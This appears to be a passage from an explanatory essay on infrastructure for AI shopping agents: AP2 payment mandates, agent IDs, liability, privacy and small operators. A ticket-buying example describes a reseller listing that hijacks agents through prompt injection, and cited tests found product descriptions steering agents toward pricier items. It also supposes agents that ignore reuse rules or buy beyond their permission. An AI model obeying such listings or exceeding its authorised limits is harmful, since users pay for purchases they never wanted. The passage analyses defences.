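Undoing an action can cause problems of its own. Chan, Wei and colleagues point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) that merchants can't predict demand if customers reverse orders at widely varying rates. Users and developers may also supervise agents less carefully if somebody else pays to undo the mistakes. Some harm, such as physical injury, can't be undone. Free cancellation could even help a ticket hoarder, who could buy forty seats and return any that didn't resell.

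### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a fan wants two seats for a sold-out concert at tickets.example, for no more than $200 in total, and will wait until midnight on Friday. The steps below follow AP2's "human not present" mode, described in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*. The concert and the limits for the seller are invented.

1. The agent repeats back what it understands the task to be. The fan approves the limits on a screen that ordinary software, not a language model, controls.
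2. This produces two signed "open" mandates. One covers the purchase (two seats, this concert) and the other covers the payment (one card, at most $200). Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them, and both expire at midnight on Friday.
3. The fan goes to work. On Thursday, two seats come back on sale at $90 each. The agent puts them in a basket, and the seller signs a description of the basket with its total of $180.
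4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this basket. Each contains a hash of the seller's description, so neither fits any other basket.
5. The company that holds the fan's card details checks the signatures, the expiry date and the amount. Since $180 is less than $200, it releases a payment credential for this purchase.
6. The seller checks that the basket is the one it signed and that it meets the fan's conditions for the purchase.
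7. The seller applies its own limits. It allows four tickets per account, asks the fan to confirm any new delivery address, emails the fan a receipt and accepts cancellations for an hour.

The seller and the payment company also return signed receipts, which together with the mandates record what the fan authorised and what the agent bought.

Someone also has to track the agent's total spending. If the agent submits two $180 baskets at the same moment, each is under the $200 limit when checked alone, but together they cost $360. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse its open mandate unless the seller or payment company has rejected the previous attempt, but a faulty or hijacked agent might ignore that rule. *Provable Authority* proposes a safer method: the system reserves the money before it releases the credential. After it reserves $180 for one basket, only $20 remains, so the other basket fails.

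Now suppose the site also carries resale listings, and a dishonest reseller has worded one so that it misleads AI agents. The outcome depends on what the hijacked agent does:

| Purchase the agent attempts | Fan's permission | Seller's own limits |
|---|---|---|
| Forty seats for $3,600 | Refused, over two seats and over $200 | Refused, over four tickets |
| Four seats for $180 | Refused, over two seats | Allowed |
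| Two of the reseller's seats, with a worse view, for $200 | Allowed | Allowed |

In the last row, the agent stays within its permission, but the fan pays $20 more for worse seats. Every signature is valid and the receipt is accurate, even though the fan didn't want this purchase.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested AP2's sample shopping agents in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* and found that product descriptions often steered the agent to a more expensive item, even without containing any instructions. This problem is hard to train away because a model can learn to reject commands from strangers but still has to read product descriptions to shop. Better training may still help, since one model from another company resisted almost every time.

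AP2's designers expect some agents to be hijacked. In a security document that Louck and colleagues quote, they call preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and rely on the limits in the mandates to contain the damage. In this example, the limits keep the fan from losing more than $200. But they work only if somebody fills them in, and Louck and colleagues found that one of the two sample agents, the one for users who are present to approve the basket, left them empty.

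They also propose a defence that compares the basket with the listing the agent saw and blocks attacks that leave a mismatch between the two. The reseller's seats would match their listing, so the defence could only flag spending that the user hasn't authorised and ask for confirmation. The fan might notice the problem if the confirmation showed the $180 seats beside the $200 ones.

All of this evidence comes from tests. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment of AP2 to study, so they built their own. They also concluded that a purchase with valid signatures may not reflect what the user wanted, because someone can manipulate the agent before it signs.

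### Someone who answers for the result

When checks fail, the fan needs more than the name of the agent's software to find out what happened and who should put it right.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate identifier for each instance, which is roughly one user's session with an AI system. The paper compares it to an aircraft's tail number, which lets people look up the history of that plane and not just its model. An agent's ID could link to past incidents, safety tests or the session that started it. If a ticket hoarder's agent launched ten others to buy four tickets each, linked IDs would show that the ten belonged together.

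The ID needs protection against forgery. Someone could alter a genuine ID in transit, invent one and attribute it to a well-known company, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encryption in transit and digital signatures address altered and invented IDs. The operator also has to tie the ID cryptographically to the agent's messages to stop someone from attaching it to a different agent.

An ID is useful for accountability only if it leads to a person or company. In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues call this link identity binding and compare it to a car's number plate. Other drivers can read the plate without learning the owner's name. Similarly, a trusted intermediary could hold an agent user's identity and reveal it only when someone needs it for legal action.

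The same paper recommends ways for people and other agents to report incidents. These would be especially useful for agents that run on a user's own computer, where no company sees what they do. The paper also considers certificates for agents, but warns that similar certificates for websites were unreliable. A company then called TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because dubious sites had more to gain from being certified.

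Even good records don't determine who pays when an agent's purchase goes wrong. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the payment companies as candidates, and offers the protocol's signed records as evidence for payment networks to use in making rules. Courts have begun to decide simpler cases. South and colleagues cite one in which Air Canada denied liability for what its chatbot had told a customer. The judge held the airline responsible because the chatbot was part of its service.

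For an agent that acts for a customer, the mandates could show whether the customer set a limit, and the logs could show whether the operator ignored it. A court applying an objective standard of care would need this information. But a court can hold someone accountable only after the damage is done, and only if it can reach them. If an anonymous operator has disappeared, a refund would help the fan more than an audit trail.

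### Six cases

The table below applies four criteria to six cases. "Authority" means whether somebody entitled to permit the act has permitted it.

| Case | Intent | Disclosure | Behaviour | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed crawler that ignores robots.txt | Unknown, possibly harmless | Good | Bad, enters areas the owner has closed | No end user involved; the owner has asked it to stay out |
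| Undeclared agent helping a disabled user | Good | Bad | Good, though it may look automated | Good, but the site has no proof |
| Signed agent driven by a card tester | Bad | Good | Bad once the failed payments add up | Bad, since the user has no right to the cards |
| Hijacked agent | Good for the user, bad for the attacker | Good if signed | May look normal | Good on paper if it stays within its limits |
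| Many well-meant agents overloading a site | Good | Can be good | Good one at a time, bad together | Good for each agent |
| Agent exceeding its permission | Good for the user | Good if signed | May look normal | Bad |

**The crawler.** Disclosure and behaviour conflict here because a crawler can sign its requests and still ignore the site owner's instructions. Flanagan (2026) notes in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* that the IETF group designing signals for AI uses of content doesn't try to determine whether anyone complied with them. The signature does let the owner record the breach against the right operator and reduce its access. The owner's request stands even if the operator sincerely believes that its index helps the site.

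Disclosure is the only criterion that counts against an agent acting for a disabled user. One of Loosemore's checks for software that asks to act for a person is "No signature, no entry", which could exclude someone who can't use the site any other way. Bandara and colleagues propose a principle of equal access that would let the agent in. A site could achieve much the same by capping risky actions for everyone. It would then have no reason to ask why the person uses an agent, a question that could force them to reveal a disability.

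A delegation token can be genuine and still not authorize a payment, because nobody can delegate a right they don't have. When a thief tells an agent to test stolen cards, the instruction is real, but only the cardholders could permit the payments. The site therefore needs to check with the card's issuer or holder, as in AP2. This would make card testing harder if thieves had to register each card first, although they might then attack the registration step.

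When an agent has been hijacked, judging it by intent depends on whose intent counts. Judging it by authority helps limit the loss, but wrongly allows the purchase of the reseller's seats. The seller would do better to cancel the order and remove the misleading listing than to block the user's account.

Agents can take a site down with their combined traffic even when each one meets every criterion. Preventing this requires a limit on total traffic, such as the queue Cloudflare planned for shopping agents.

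If a fan authorizes an agent to buy two seats and it buys three, the order looks ordinary, and the seller can detect the problem only by checking what the agent was authorized to buy. To do that, the seller must have received the limit. If the fan typed "two seats" into a chat and nobody turned that into a signed limit, the seller receives only an order for three.

If intent is the criterion, only the card tester and whoever hijacked the agent are clearly at fault in these cases. But the crawler, the overload and the agent that buys too much can also harm a site or a customer. Judging by authority covers the agent that buys too much but does not address overload. A cap on actions can help with both, without identifying anybody.

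### The burden on small operators

A large AI company can employ people to issue tokens, maintain signing keys and apply for Visa's approval, but a student who builds a shopping agent may be unable to do any of this. Small shops face a similar problem if every payment company and large retailer has its own scheme. According to AP2's documentation, supporting several incompatible schemes would be a significant barrier for them. That is an argument for a common standard, and also for adopting AP2, which is Google's.

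South and colleagues reply that their design reuses existing sign-in systems, and that AI companies could issue the tokens without changing what users see. People who run their own agents could use the same standards, but would have to set them up themselves. Each new site may also ask the user to sign in and approve the agent again.

Sites can reduce the burden by requiring proof only for actions that need it. In a 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues suggest that services could let in agents without IDs but limit the rate of their financial transactions. The student's agent could then read concert pages freely but buy tickets only at a limited rate. For a small shop, a cap on orders is probably the cheapest protection, because it doesn't depend on any agent company's cooperation.

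### Surveillance of users

Proof of authority can also be used to track people. In the scheme by South and colleagues, an identity provider that handles every sign-in could see which services a person's agent visits and build a profile from them. South and colleagues suggest giving each site a different pseudonym for the same user. They also discuss verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that let the user reveal only the part a site needs.

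AP2 applies the same idea to the fan's limits. The agent must disclose to each party only the conditions that party needs to check. The company holding the card needs to know about the $200 limit, but the seller doesn't. This protects the fan's money as well as their privacy, since a seller who knew the limit could raise a $180 price to $200. The separation is weaker if one company plays both roles, which AP2 allows.

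Some site owners want more information. Akamai regrets that businesses lose sales leads when an agent visits in place of a person, and hopes sites could use the details in its proposed tokens to win those people back. A fan who only wanted to compare prices might then receive marketing from every seller the agent had visited. The seller has a good reason to check that an order is within the fan's permission, but not to learn who else is reading the page.

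Identity binding has the same problem even when an intermediary keeps the names secret, because intermediaries can leak data and governments can demand it. Chan and colleagues (2025) accept that reduced anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, and conclude that binding won't suit every use of agents.

### Harm that stays within every limit

A limit restricts the harm from one action, but an attacker may need only a little from each of many people. If the reseller's listing misleads 5,000 agents and each fan overpays by $20, they lose $100,000 in total. No purchase exceeds its limit, and few fans will complain about $20. The seller or a payment company could notice that agents choose this listing unusually often, but only by examining many purchases together.

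Harm can also build up without an attacker. Loosemore reports that objections to property valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. People used the service deliberately, so agents weren't acting alone, but agents could make filing even easier. Each resident has a right to object, can prove their identity and files only one objection, so a cap of one per household wouldn't reduce the number of objections.

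The municipality could hire staff, use software to sort the objections or make its valuations easier to understand. If many of the objections are justified, part of the extra work comes from past errors that people had found too tedious to challenge. Loosemore says that checks on agents won't solve all of this.
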